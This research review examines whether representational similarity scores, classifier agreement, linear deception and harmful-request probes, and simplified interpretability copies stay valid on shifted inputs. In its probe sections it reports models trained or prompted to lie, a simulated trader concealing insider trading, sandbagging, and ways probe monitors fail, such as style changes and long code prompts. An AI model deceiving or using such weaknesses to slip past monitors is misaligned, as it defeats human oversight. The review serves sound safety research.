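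On some datasets, the similarities between networks were inconsistent with those on almost every other dataset. These included FGVC Aircraft (photographs of aircraft types) and two medical datasets, one of retinas and one of tissue samples. ImageNet, the usual benchmark for image classifiers, showed a milder inconsistency, mainly with the low-resolution pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most of these differences shrank for self-supervised models, but Aircraft remained an exception.

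Ciernik and colleagues conclude that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer" from one dataset to another. This is too strong for the ordering of pairs, which they call largely consistent, but it fits the absolute scores and the outlying datasets better. A correlation of 0.756 means that the scores on one dataset account for about 57 per cent of the variance in the scores on another. The average correlation also depends on which 23 datasets they chose, and many contain ordinary photographs of objects. An auditor who compares two models on such photographs before a hospital uses them on tissue samples should expect the similarities to transfer less well than the average suggests.

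### Do large models converge on one representation?

These results bear on *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. One of the paper's reasons is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

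Huh and colleagues mainly measure how much two networks' nearest neighbours overlap. For each input, they find the k inputs with the closest activations in each network, then calculate the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. They compared 78 vision models on Places-365, a collection of photographs of scenes, and found that the models that performed best on other tasks were also the most alike. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models had more neighbours in common with the vision models.

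Ciernik and colleagues found that the link between representational similarity and performance depends on the dataset. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, two models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations, and no two accurate models had dissimilar ones. On ImageNet, many pairs of models classified well despite low CKA scores. The researchers suggest that varied pictures offer more contextual clues, so several strategies can succeed.

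Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two effects that inflate similarity scores. Even two tables of unrelated random numbers have an expected CKA above zero, and it grows with the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, which favours deep networks because they have more layers to compare. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions many times and repeated the whole calculation each time, including the choice of the best layers. They set a score to zero unless it exceeded the level that only 5 per cent of shuffled scores reach, and rescaled the rest so that a perfect match still scored 1.

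Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap of ten nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They write at one point that the trend in CKA disappears, but a correlation of 0.45 suggests that some of it remains.

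Evidence of similarity from nearest neighbours also weakens as the collection of inputs grows. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions as queries but drew the neighbours from increasingly large pools. Between one vision model and one language model, the overlap of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in a pool of 1,024 to 0.008 in a pool of 15 million. In a small pool, both models may match a car to the same picture and caption because no other car is available. In a large pool, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

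Two vision models or two language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large pools, although a finer test might lower the overlap between any two networks. The overlap between vision and language also remained stable when the number of neighbours stayed at 1 per cent of the pool's size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian version is really agreement about broad categories.

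They checked this on ImageNet, using captions of up to 500 words. CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of its level between two vision models, while a measure that correlates all the pairwise distances reached only 51 to 58 per cent. The few directions with the most variation dominate CKA, as size did in the two-network example, and in these data they separate broad categories. Captions longer than 100 to 250 words brought no further improvement, so missing detail in the captions does not explain the whole gap. In a separate test on the original 1,024 pairs, the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had found did not continue for recent language models with better scores on reasoning benchmarks. It partly continued on two benchmarks closer to next-word prediction.

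Later papers have tried to explain why these tests disagree. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the disagreement to the different criteria of alignment, which they arrange in a single mathematical ordering. One criterion, from *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), compares trees of links that join all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that it mostly measures the same thing as the overlap of single nearest neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that models alone are unlikely to explain alignment, because a representation depends on both the model and the data it receives. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, on philosophical grounds, that similar internal structure does not establish what a network represents, since a spurious correlation could produce the similarity.

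The convergence claim is therefore best supported for broad categories on varied data. Testing two models on a thousand varied pictures mostly shows whether they separate cars from dogs in the same way. If they do, that is only weak evidence that they would arrange two thousand pictures of cars alike.

### Equivalent networks with low similarity scores

The opposite error is also possible, because two networks can perform the same task equally well and still have a low similarity score. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) identifies symmetries in the inputs as one cause.

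Their simplest example is a network whose inputs are directions on a circle. Each of its four ReLU neurons responds most strongly to one preferred direction, and the preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. These four directions can be rotated together by any angle φ, and a linear readout can still recover the input perfectly from the four activations as long as its weights are rotated by the same angle.

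The similarities between the activations do depend on φ. Take two inputs at 0 and 90 degrees. If φ is 0, the first input activates only the first neuron and the second activates only the second, so the dot product of their activations is zero. If φ is 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally and the inputs share one of these neurons, so the dot product is 0.5. In general it is sin φ · cos φ. CKA ignores rotations in the space of activations, but turning the preferred directions is a rotation in the space of inputs, and because of the ReLU rule it does not amount to a rotation of the activations. For the four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the formula above gives a CKA of 0.82 between the networks with φ at 0 and 45 degrees.

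Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in trained networks. They trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct a handwritten Japanese character from 180 rotated copies of it, and estimated each network's φ from its neurons. The more two networks differed in φ, the lower their CKA (r = −0.91). φ had no clear relation to how well a network reconstructed the pictures (r = 0.03). Adding neurons of the same tuning width shrinks the effect, but a large layer may still show it. In some training runs, the weights of fifteen neurons lined up in only four directions.

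Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that average performance is the same for every φ if all rotations are equally common in the data and the task treats them alike. If most characters in deployment are upright, or if the task is to detect upside-down ones, two networks that performed equally well in the test may perform differently. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also varied the starting angle for three standard image models and again found that CKA changed, but they did not show that the versions were equivalent for those models' tasks.

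### Inputs chosen to separate two networks

Natural datasets may contain few inputs that reveal a difference between two networks. Researchers can search for such inputs directly instead of enlarging the dataset.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) made "controversial stimuli" by adjusting an image's pixels step by step until two classifiers confidently assigned it to different classes. They used handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, and asked people to judge the resulting images. The classifiers that came closest to people's judgements were ones that model how images are distributed, but no classifier matched people fully.

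Feather and colleagues (2023) searched for "model metamers", images that produce nearly the same activations as a given natural image at a chosen layer of a network. People often could not recognise the metamers for late layers. Other networks often could not either, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that its task does not require it to ignore. In the example of the two networks with a neuron for size, two objects that differ only in colour are metamers for the second network but not for the first.

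Both methods can produce images far from any natural one. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, by Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), starts from a natural image and looks for small changes that some networks respond to much more strongly than others. Suppose each network in the size example also has a neuron for the feature it lacked, a tenth as strong. On the first dataset, CKA is still 0.94. But a small change of colour moves the first network's activations ten times as far as the second's, and a small change of texture does the reverse. These two changes are the principal distortions, and they reveal a difference that barely lowers the CKA score on a large dataset.

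A separating input proves that two networks are not exactly equivalent, but it does not show how often they will disagree in use, because such inputs may be very rare under the deployment distribution Q.

### When agreement between classifiers carries over

On many natural shifts, classifiers' disagreement is much more regular than the worst-case bounds would allow. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of independently trained networks on more than 20 shifts. For each pair of networks they measured the share of inputs that received the same label, first on familiar data and then on shifted data. On many shifts, the two shares had a simple relation:

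Φ⁻¹(agreement on Q) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on P) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, and a and b are constants for the particular shift. On six of the eight shifts that the paper examines most closely, the line explained between 97 and 99.7 per cent of the variance, so agreement on P predicts agreement on Q, although the two levels can differ. For pictures with artificial snow, a was 0.766 and b was −0.266, so two networks that agree on 90 per cent of ordinary pictures would agree on about 76 per cent of snowy ones.

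An auditor cannot draw this line from P alone, because finding a and b requires unlabelled inputs from Q. Anyone who has those inputs can measure the disagreement between two particular networks directly, so the line is useful mainly for estimating accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that when the accuracies of networks on P and Q also lie on a line, that line has nearly the same slope and intercept as the one for agreement. One can therefore estimate accuracy on Q without labels from Q, and on shifts of this kind their estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. The two lines matched for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier.

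The relation failed on the other two shifts. For tissue images from different hospitals, the line explained only 23 per cent of the variance in agreement, and for wildlife photographs from different cameras it explained 42 per cent. Tissue images were also among the outliers in the CKA comparisons. On these two shifts accuracy did not follow a line closely either, so an auditor can treat a poor fit for agreement as a reason not to trust the estimate.

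When networks are trained from the same pretrained model, their agreement may carry over very well to new inputs without being evidence that their answers are right. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examined copies of a large pretrained model, each trained a little further on one task. Copies that differed only in the order or selection of their training examples agreed almost as often on shifted data as on familiar data, while their accuracy fell. They were making the same mistakes, so estimates of accuracy based on their agreement were too high. Starting each copy's final layer from different random weights restored the match between the agreement and accuracy lines. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, this reduced the average relative error of the estimates from 37 per cent, with reordered data, to 15 per cent.

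Other work has looked for the conditions under which the lines exist. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) derives them for a simplified model, in which the lines for disagreement and error have the same slope but can have different intercepts. Spurious correlations are one cause of failure. They made the agreement method considerably less effective in experiments in *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), where the shift changed the mix of subgroups in the data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) studied digits whose colour usually indicated the correct label. When some training labels were wrong and the networks fitted them all, the usual relation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data no longer held. It still held if training stopped earlier.

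*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison so far, tested ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, one of them based on agreement, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, which earlier studies had used most often. On natural shifts, such as new camera locations or different groups of people, the methods generally failed.

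## Do probes with equal test scores measure the same thing?

A probe is a classifier, so two probes can agree on familiar inputs and disagree on new ones, just as two networks can. Researchers usually train a linear probe in four steps.

1. Run the network on labelled texts, for example honest and deceptive replies, and record the activation vector a at one layer. Every token has its own vector, so they take the last one or an average.
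2. Compute the reading wᵀa + b for each text, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. The logistic function turns this reading into a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A penalty on the squared weights stops them from growing without limit.
4. Score the probe on labelled texts left out of the training.

The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks the examples almost perfectly in reverse.

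AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, and it is 1 when every positive example ranks above every negative one. Two linear readouts can both achieve this on P without giving the same readings, which would require the difference between their weights to lie in the null space of M. Many directions can do so when two properties occur together in the training data. Suppose one neuron's activation is 1 for a false statement and −1 for a true one, and another's is 2 for a nervous tone and −2 for a calm one. If every false statement in the training data sounds nervous and every true one calm, either neuron alone gives an AUROC of 1. A probe trained with the penalty weights the two neurons in the proportion 1 to 2, because this separates the classes most for a given sum of squared weights. Its reading is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 for a false statement in a calm tone and 3 for a true statement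 in a nervous tone. On such statements its AUROC is 0, while a probe that reads only the first neuron still has an AUROC of 1.

Probes on real networks can use many different directions to classify the same statements well. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the language model Llama 3.3 70B's activations for true and false statements from several domains. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the procedure. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, yet each classified statements well in every domain.

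The angle between two probes is therefore a poor guide to whether they measure the same thing. Ying and colleagues instead compared two lists of weights, w and v, by

cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. For encodings A and B in the earlier two-neuron example, the ordinary cosine is always 0, but this one is 0.995 on P and 0 on Q. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98 per cent of the variance in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, against 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Calculating it requires a probe trained on the second dataset, so it can explain a failure of transfer but cannot predict one where labels are missing.

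### Truth or the expected answer?

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which two properties a probe might measure coincide exactly on some inputs. The system prompt (the instructions a network receives before the user's message) states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The network should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained on those trials to detect the truth is identical to one trained to detect the prescribed answer. Testing the probe on more ally trials cannot show which of the two it measures. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1.

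One of the networks was a copy of Gemma 2 9B that Jayabahu had rewarded for lying to rivals, and it lied on every rival trial in the test. The true bit could still be decoded from its final layer on those trials, where a probe trained on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained only on ally trials averaged 0.006, and from that score alone a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had stopped representing the truth. The combined probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole gain. Since the prompt states the bit, the combined probe may have read a retained copy of it.

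Jayabahu found that probes with equal test scores can measure different things. He varied the system prompt of Llama 3.1 8B while keeping the weights fixed. For one version of the prompt, he compared a probe trained on that version with a probe trained on a reference version. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials, the first probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.080 and the reference probe's was 0.986. Across all 14 versions, the reference probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000, while probes retrained for each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000. Anyone who looked only at the retrained probes could have concluded that some prompts reverse the network's representation of truth, when only the probe had changed.

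### The training data behind deception probes

Most deception probes have similarly ambiguous labels because researchers usually instruct the network to deceive, as they have few examples of networks that deceive on their own initiative. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) developed the standard method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. The system prompt begins "Pretend you are an honest person" or "Pretend you are a dishonest person." The researchers supply the same factual statement as the network's reply to both prompts and train the probe to identify which prompt came before it. They leave out the last few tokens of the reply so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true.

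According to Jayabahu's summary, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception very unlike anything in their training data. In one test, a simulated trader concealed insider trading. But the probes sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that how well a probe transfers to new data depends on what makes the examples deceptive. Of its five probes, three scored perfectly on familiar data and the other two scored 0.948 and 0.996. Four of the five still scored above 0.95 on an unseen dataset, AI Liar, in which honest and deceptive examples again differ only in the prompt. On a dataset of role-playing scenarios, where the content of the reply makes it deceptive, the best probe scored 0.706. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on the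 role-playing data with Llama 3.3 70B, so the size of the network may also matter.

The wording of the prompts also matters a great deal. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in the scores, and each of the other factors explained less than 3 per cent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 per cent.

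They then tested probes on ten datasets of replies written by Gemma. The standard instruction pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best general probe, which they selected using a small validation sample, scored 0.721, a gain of 0.032. They also wrote instruction pairs for particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Using the best of these for each dataset gave a mean of 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the standard pair.

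The gain of 0.108 depends on choosing the best probe from its results on the same dataset. It is an upper limit, because the best of many probes will look better than average even if the differences are due to chance. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half in 45 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. They also generated test data for 16 known types of deception. The probe matching each type beat the standard one for 12 of them, but was among the top three for only 8. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps, but often does not identify the best probe.

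On nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on part of the dataset itself scored at least 0.993 on the rest, so missing information was not the main obstacle. The standard probe was measuring something else. In one example, Gemma was told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, but it answered a question about faulty software truthfully. The standard probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may classify a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

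They conclude that such probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The dominance of the instruction pair fits this conclusion, but we would expect the same result if the probes only detected which instruction the network received.

### Changes of style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether deception probes still work after a harmless change in how a network writes. He used four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and 1,000 factual questions. Each network answered every question twice, once when prompted to be honest and once when prompted to answer falsely. Kumar trained probes on the last token of the replies. He then added to both kinds of prompt an instruction to write in one of eight styles, such as like a pirate, a small child or a robot. He tested the same probes on 200 honest and 200 deceptive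 replies in each style.

| Gemma 3 model | AUROC, original style | Mean over eight styles | Lowest and highest style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.499–0.820 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.542–0.865 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.566–0.672 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.429–0.544 |

The probe for the largest network fell to chance in every style. Kumar attributes this to larger networks following the style instruction more closely, which removes the cues the probe relied on.

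To test whether broader training would help, Kumar trained new probes for the 4B and 27B networks on the original replies plus four of the styles. On the other four styles, they reached a mean AUROC of 0.979 and 0.983. Kumar concludes that the collapse was entirely due to narrow training data, but his own comparison does not support so strong a claim. In this second experiment, probes trained only on the original style already scored 0.916 and 0.921 on the same four styles, so the varied training added about 0.06. The 27B probe from the first experiment had averaged 0.485 on these styles, so most of the recovery came without varied training. Kumar attributes the difference between the two experiments to his move from layer 27 to layer 34 in the 27B network. That move cannot explain why the 4B probe also did better than in the first experiment, scoring 0.916 against 0.778.

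Varied training still helped, most of all with sarcastic replies, where scores rose from about 0.80 to 0.93. But the experiment also shows that two probes at different layers of one network can both score almost perfectly on the original data and differ greatly once the style changes.

Kumar also reports that a single direction gives an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and rejects the hypothesis that deception lies along one direction. He tested the first principal component, the direction along which the training activations vary most, which need not be the one that best separates honest from deceptive replies. With five principal components, the scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.99. Every linear probe ranks replies along a single direction, w, and Kumar's full probes scored at least 0.998. His result therefore shows only that the signal does not coincide with the direction of largest variation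 in the activations.

His tests on other datasets are better evidence against a universal deception direction. The 27B probe trained on factual questions scored 0.460 on role-playing scenarios and 0.147 on MASK, a set of replies that contradict what the network appears to believe. A score of 0.147 means the probe's ranking was largely reversed.

### Searching for directions that transfer

A probe can transfer poorly even when its training data contain a useful direction, because training may pick a different one. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. In two, the network acts as a trader and may conceal its use of insider information, either in a report or when asked about it later. In the third, called sandbagging,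 it deliberately underperforms on some tasks.

Yoo and Skapars represented the activations using the first 100 principal components of the role-playing data. A greedy search then repeatedly added the component that most improved the result on the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from role-playing examples, but the search used labels from the new dataset to choose components, so they present the result as an upper limit. Between 8 and 15 components were enough on average.

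| AUROC on the new dataset | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with the new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the remaining dataset, where the network answers a direct question about insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

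The useful components were neither the ones that varied most nor the ones the original probe weighted most heavily. A probe restricted to its most heavily weighted components transferred about as well as the full probe. The role-playing data therefore contained directions that worked on other data, but ordinary training produced a probe that relied mostly on different directions.

Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose the components without labels, because an auditor who faces a new kind of deception has none. They showed another language model the role-playing examples with the highest and lowest values on each component and asked it how likely the component was to help detect deception in other settings. It gave a high rating to a component that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, and a low rating to one that mainly separated talk of illness and leave from talk of projects.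 The 19 components with the top rating in two rounds closed 78 per cent of the gap to the upper limit for insider-trading reports, but only 25 per cent for sandbagging. These results are encouraging, but they come from one network and one training dataset.

### Probes for harmful requests

How well a probe detects harmful requests depends heavily on the examples in each class. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven language models, each time using one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were at least 98 per cent accurate on familiar data, but recognised between 0 and 43 per cent of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two unseen collections of harmful requests.

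These figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold, but Wang and colleagues' results for harmless requests suggest that lowering the threshold would not fix the problem. In 9 of the 14 combinations of network and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless requests in an unseen dataset than of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

Three further tests help to explain the failure. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was almost as accurate as the probes on familiar data, mostly scoring above 95 per cent. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of the requests but kept their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes wrongly flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless requests, but classified 83 to 100 per cent correctly once they were rephrased. The probes evidently relied heavily on sentence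 patterns. When prompted, the networks correctly labelled at least 96 per cent of the requests in both collections of harmful requests, so they could detect harm that the probes missed.

Wang and colleagues think superficial pattern-learning is inherent to probing because other types of classifier failed in the same way. But all those classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, which contained no harmless requests structured like the harmful ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their training data included harmless examples that resemble attacks. On short prompts, an ordinary linear probe missed 14 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the harmless look-alikes.

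The same probe missed 99.13 per cent of the attacks in prompts that also contained large amounts of computer code. It averages its readings over all tokens, so a short request hardly affects the result in a long prompt. If 100 tokens of a request read +5 and all other tokens read −1, the average is +2 in a prompt of 200 tokens but about −1 in a prompt of 900,000. Taking the maximum of a running average instead reduced the misses to 1.73 per cent, without any training on long prompts. The direction had therefore still carried a signal in long prompts, which the averaging had hidden. However, the change also raised false alarms on harmless long prompts from 0.5 to 13.55 per cent.

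Kramár and colleagues found two better remedies. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.88 per cent of the long attacks when trained only on short prompts, but 1.34 per cent when trained on long ones too. Adding the long prompts meant that training took 22 times the resources. Another design, which uses the highest average score within short windows of text, missed 3.03 per cent after training on short prompts alone, with false alarms on 1.23 per cent of harmless long prompts. No probe was best on every shift in the inputs. The attention probe trained on long prompts still missed 29 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both varied training data and a suitable design.

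### Did the probes ever measure deception?

These probes may have failed because they measured something that accompanied deception in the training data rather than deception itself. Or they may have measured deception, but only within a narrow range of inputs, which broader training can widen.

Kumar's data offer some support for the view that the probes never measured deception. In 29 to 41 per cent of the replies labelled deceptive, the network had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probe distinguished these replies from honest ones as well as it did actual lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both groups in the two networks tested. It therefore detects something that is present whether or not the network actually lies. Kumar thinks this is more likely to be the prompt itself than an intention to deceive, but he does not rule out the latter. He did rule out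 the network's uncertainty about the next word, since removing everything correlated with it lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. Because both groups scored near the maximum against honest replies, we cannot tell from his test whether the probe would rank actual lies above failed ones.

The strong results of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that such probes detect more than an explicit instruction to lie, because the network in the insider trading test concealed its trading without being told to lie. The probes could still be detecting a correlate of deception, such as a defensive tone.

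Research on truth probes gives more support to the narrow-range explanation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in capable networks, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically transformed statements and short question-answering tasks, but cautions that they may capture what people widely believe as well as what is true. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a network changes its answer to match the user's opinion. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each, so the low scores do not show that the domains lack a common direction.

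However, a probe's success after broader training does not show that the original probe measured the right thing, because retraining produces a different probe. In four of Jayabahu's networks, the cosine between the directions learned from ally trials and from mixed trials was only 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer. Training on mixed trials showed that the truth could be read from the networks, but the original probe had ranked the rival trials in reverse.

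To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary lying independently of whatever usually accompanies it. For probes trained on instructions, it needs both lies and truthful answers from a network told to lie, and both from a network given no such instruction. Researchers would apply the existing probe without retraining it. If the probe measures lying, it should rank lies above truthful answers under each kind of prompt. If it measures the instruction, it should score near 0.5 within each kind and separate only the two kinds of prompt. A probe for the intention to deceive would be harder to identify, since a network told to lie may intend to do so and fail.

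Researchers could then train new probes on more and more kinds of lie, always leaving one kind out for the test, to find out whether broader training widens the range. They should keep the number of examples and the layer fixed, because both changed along with the training data in some of the experiments above. If the score on the omitted kind rises steadily as kinds are added, the probes are learning something the different kinds of lie have in common. If the probes score well only on kinds included in their training, a high score on all of them may only mean that the probe combines several proxies.

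None of these experiments fully meets these conditions. Kumar held out styles of writing, but every reply followed an instruction to lie or to be honest. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on every domain they tested it on. Jayabahu separated truth from the prescribed answer, but in a game whose prompt states the truth, and no network deceived reliably when it had to infer the bit. Yoo and Skapars' selection without new labels comes closest to a test on an omitted kind of deception, and it worked much better for insider trading than for sandbagging. The evidence on deception so far only partly supports the narrow-range explanation. Some of what these probes detect carries over to lies that nobody requested, but we can't tell how much from a near-perfect score on instructed lies.

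## Does a simplified copy of a model stay faithful on new inputs?

To explain how a network produces its outputs, researchers often build a simplified copy by replacing one part with something easier to understand and leaving the rest unchanged. If the copy gives nearly the same outputs, they study it in place of the original. A copy's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the original.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified copy of a model can be almost perfectly faithful on familiar inputs but much less faithful on new ones.

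### Matching brackets with fewer dimensions

The models were two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 "sentences" of brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten levels deep. In ([]), for example, the square brackets are at depth 2. To predict the type of the next closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed.

The trained networks seem to do this in two steps. The first layer computes the depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the matching bracket. The second layer's attention head computes a query and a key for each position, both vectors of 32 numbers. The dot product of one position's query with an earlier position's key determines how much information the head carries from the earlier position to the later one.

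Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three ways.

1. **Fewer dimensions.** They applied singular value decomposition to the keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences. This finds the few directions that account for most of the vectors' squared length. They then projected every key and query onto those directions.
2. **Clustering.** They grouped the keys and queries from the same sentences into clusters, and replaced each vector with the nearest cluster centre.
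3. **One-hot attention.** They made the head take all its information from the highest-scoring position and none from the others. This requires no data.

Some test sentences repeated a pattern of opening and closing brackets from the training set but with different bracket types. Others had a new pattern, or deeper nesting than any training sentence. The original networks were perfectly accurate on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75 per cent accurate on deeper nesting.

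With only four dimensions, the copy made the same prediction as the original on nearly all sentences with familiar patterns. On sentences with new patterns, its predictions often differed from the original's, although the original still handled them almost perfectly. Copies simplified by clustering showed the same kind of gap. A researcher who studied only these copies would have underestimated how well the networks generalise.

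The copies' mistakes suggest that they lost fine differences in bracket depth. A bracket and its partner always have an even number of brackets between them, and whether the depth is odd or even is a prominent feature of the keys and queries. The copies preserved this feature, so when they picked a wrong position, it tended to be off by an even number of steps. On deeper sentences, a copy with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

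One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It was faithful on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original, so someone who relied on this copy would have overestimated the network. On the more deeply nested sentences, the original head sometimes gives the right position the highest weight but also takes in too much from other positions, and the simplification removes that interference.

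Comparing familiar patterns with new ones does not isolate the effect of distribution shift. Long patterns almost never repeat, so the familiar ones all had at most 30 brackets. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sentences from the same source as the training data, almost all had new patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those for long sentences with new patterns. Testing the copies on a random sample from P would therefore have revealed much of the failure. The copies also made errors on new patterns of at most 32 brackets, so length may not fully explain the failure. Only the tests on deeper nesting clearly used inputs from outside P.

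### Copies of models that complete code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks that predict the next character of a computer program. The networks had four layers with four attention heads each, and learned from about 200,000 Java functions. The researchers simplified one head at a time by reducing its dimensions, then measured how often the simplified copy agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data.

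The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which are often predictable from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had already appeared in the function. Reducing one attention head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent on Java, and to as little as 61 per cent on an unseen language. This head appears to be part of an "induction" mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The discarded dimensions evidently matter more for copying names in unfamiliar languages than in Java.

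On Java functions nested more deeply than the training data, the simplified copies agreed with the original models no less overall. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so a network can predict it without matching brackets exactly. Their results for closing brackets alone fit this explanation. On these, the copies agreed less with the originals at greater depth, and the gap grew somewhat when the researchers chose the bracket types at random and added more types.

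Friedman and colleagues also trained networks to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Simplified copies were as faithful on new combinations with the verb "jump" as on familiar instructions, but slightly less faithful on longer command sequences. A shift in the inputs therefore does not always make a simplified copy less faithful. All these networks were small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time. They point out that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger errors.

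### Missing data or weak features?

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. One is that the data used to fit the simplification contain too little of what the new inputs require. Their plots of deeper sentences support this. The new depths appear roughly where one would expect but are less clearly separated, perhaps because the network encodes them partly in directions that shallower sentences hardly use. Similarly, neuroscientists could not have learned from experiments with simple bars and grids that some neurons in the retina respond only to an object moving differently from its background.

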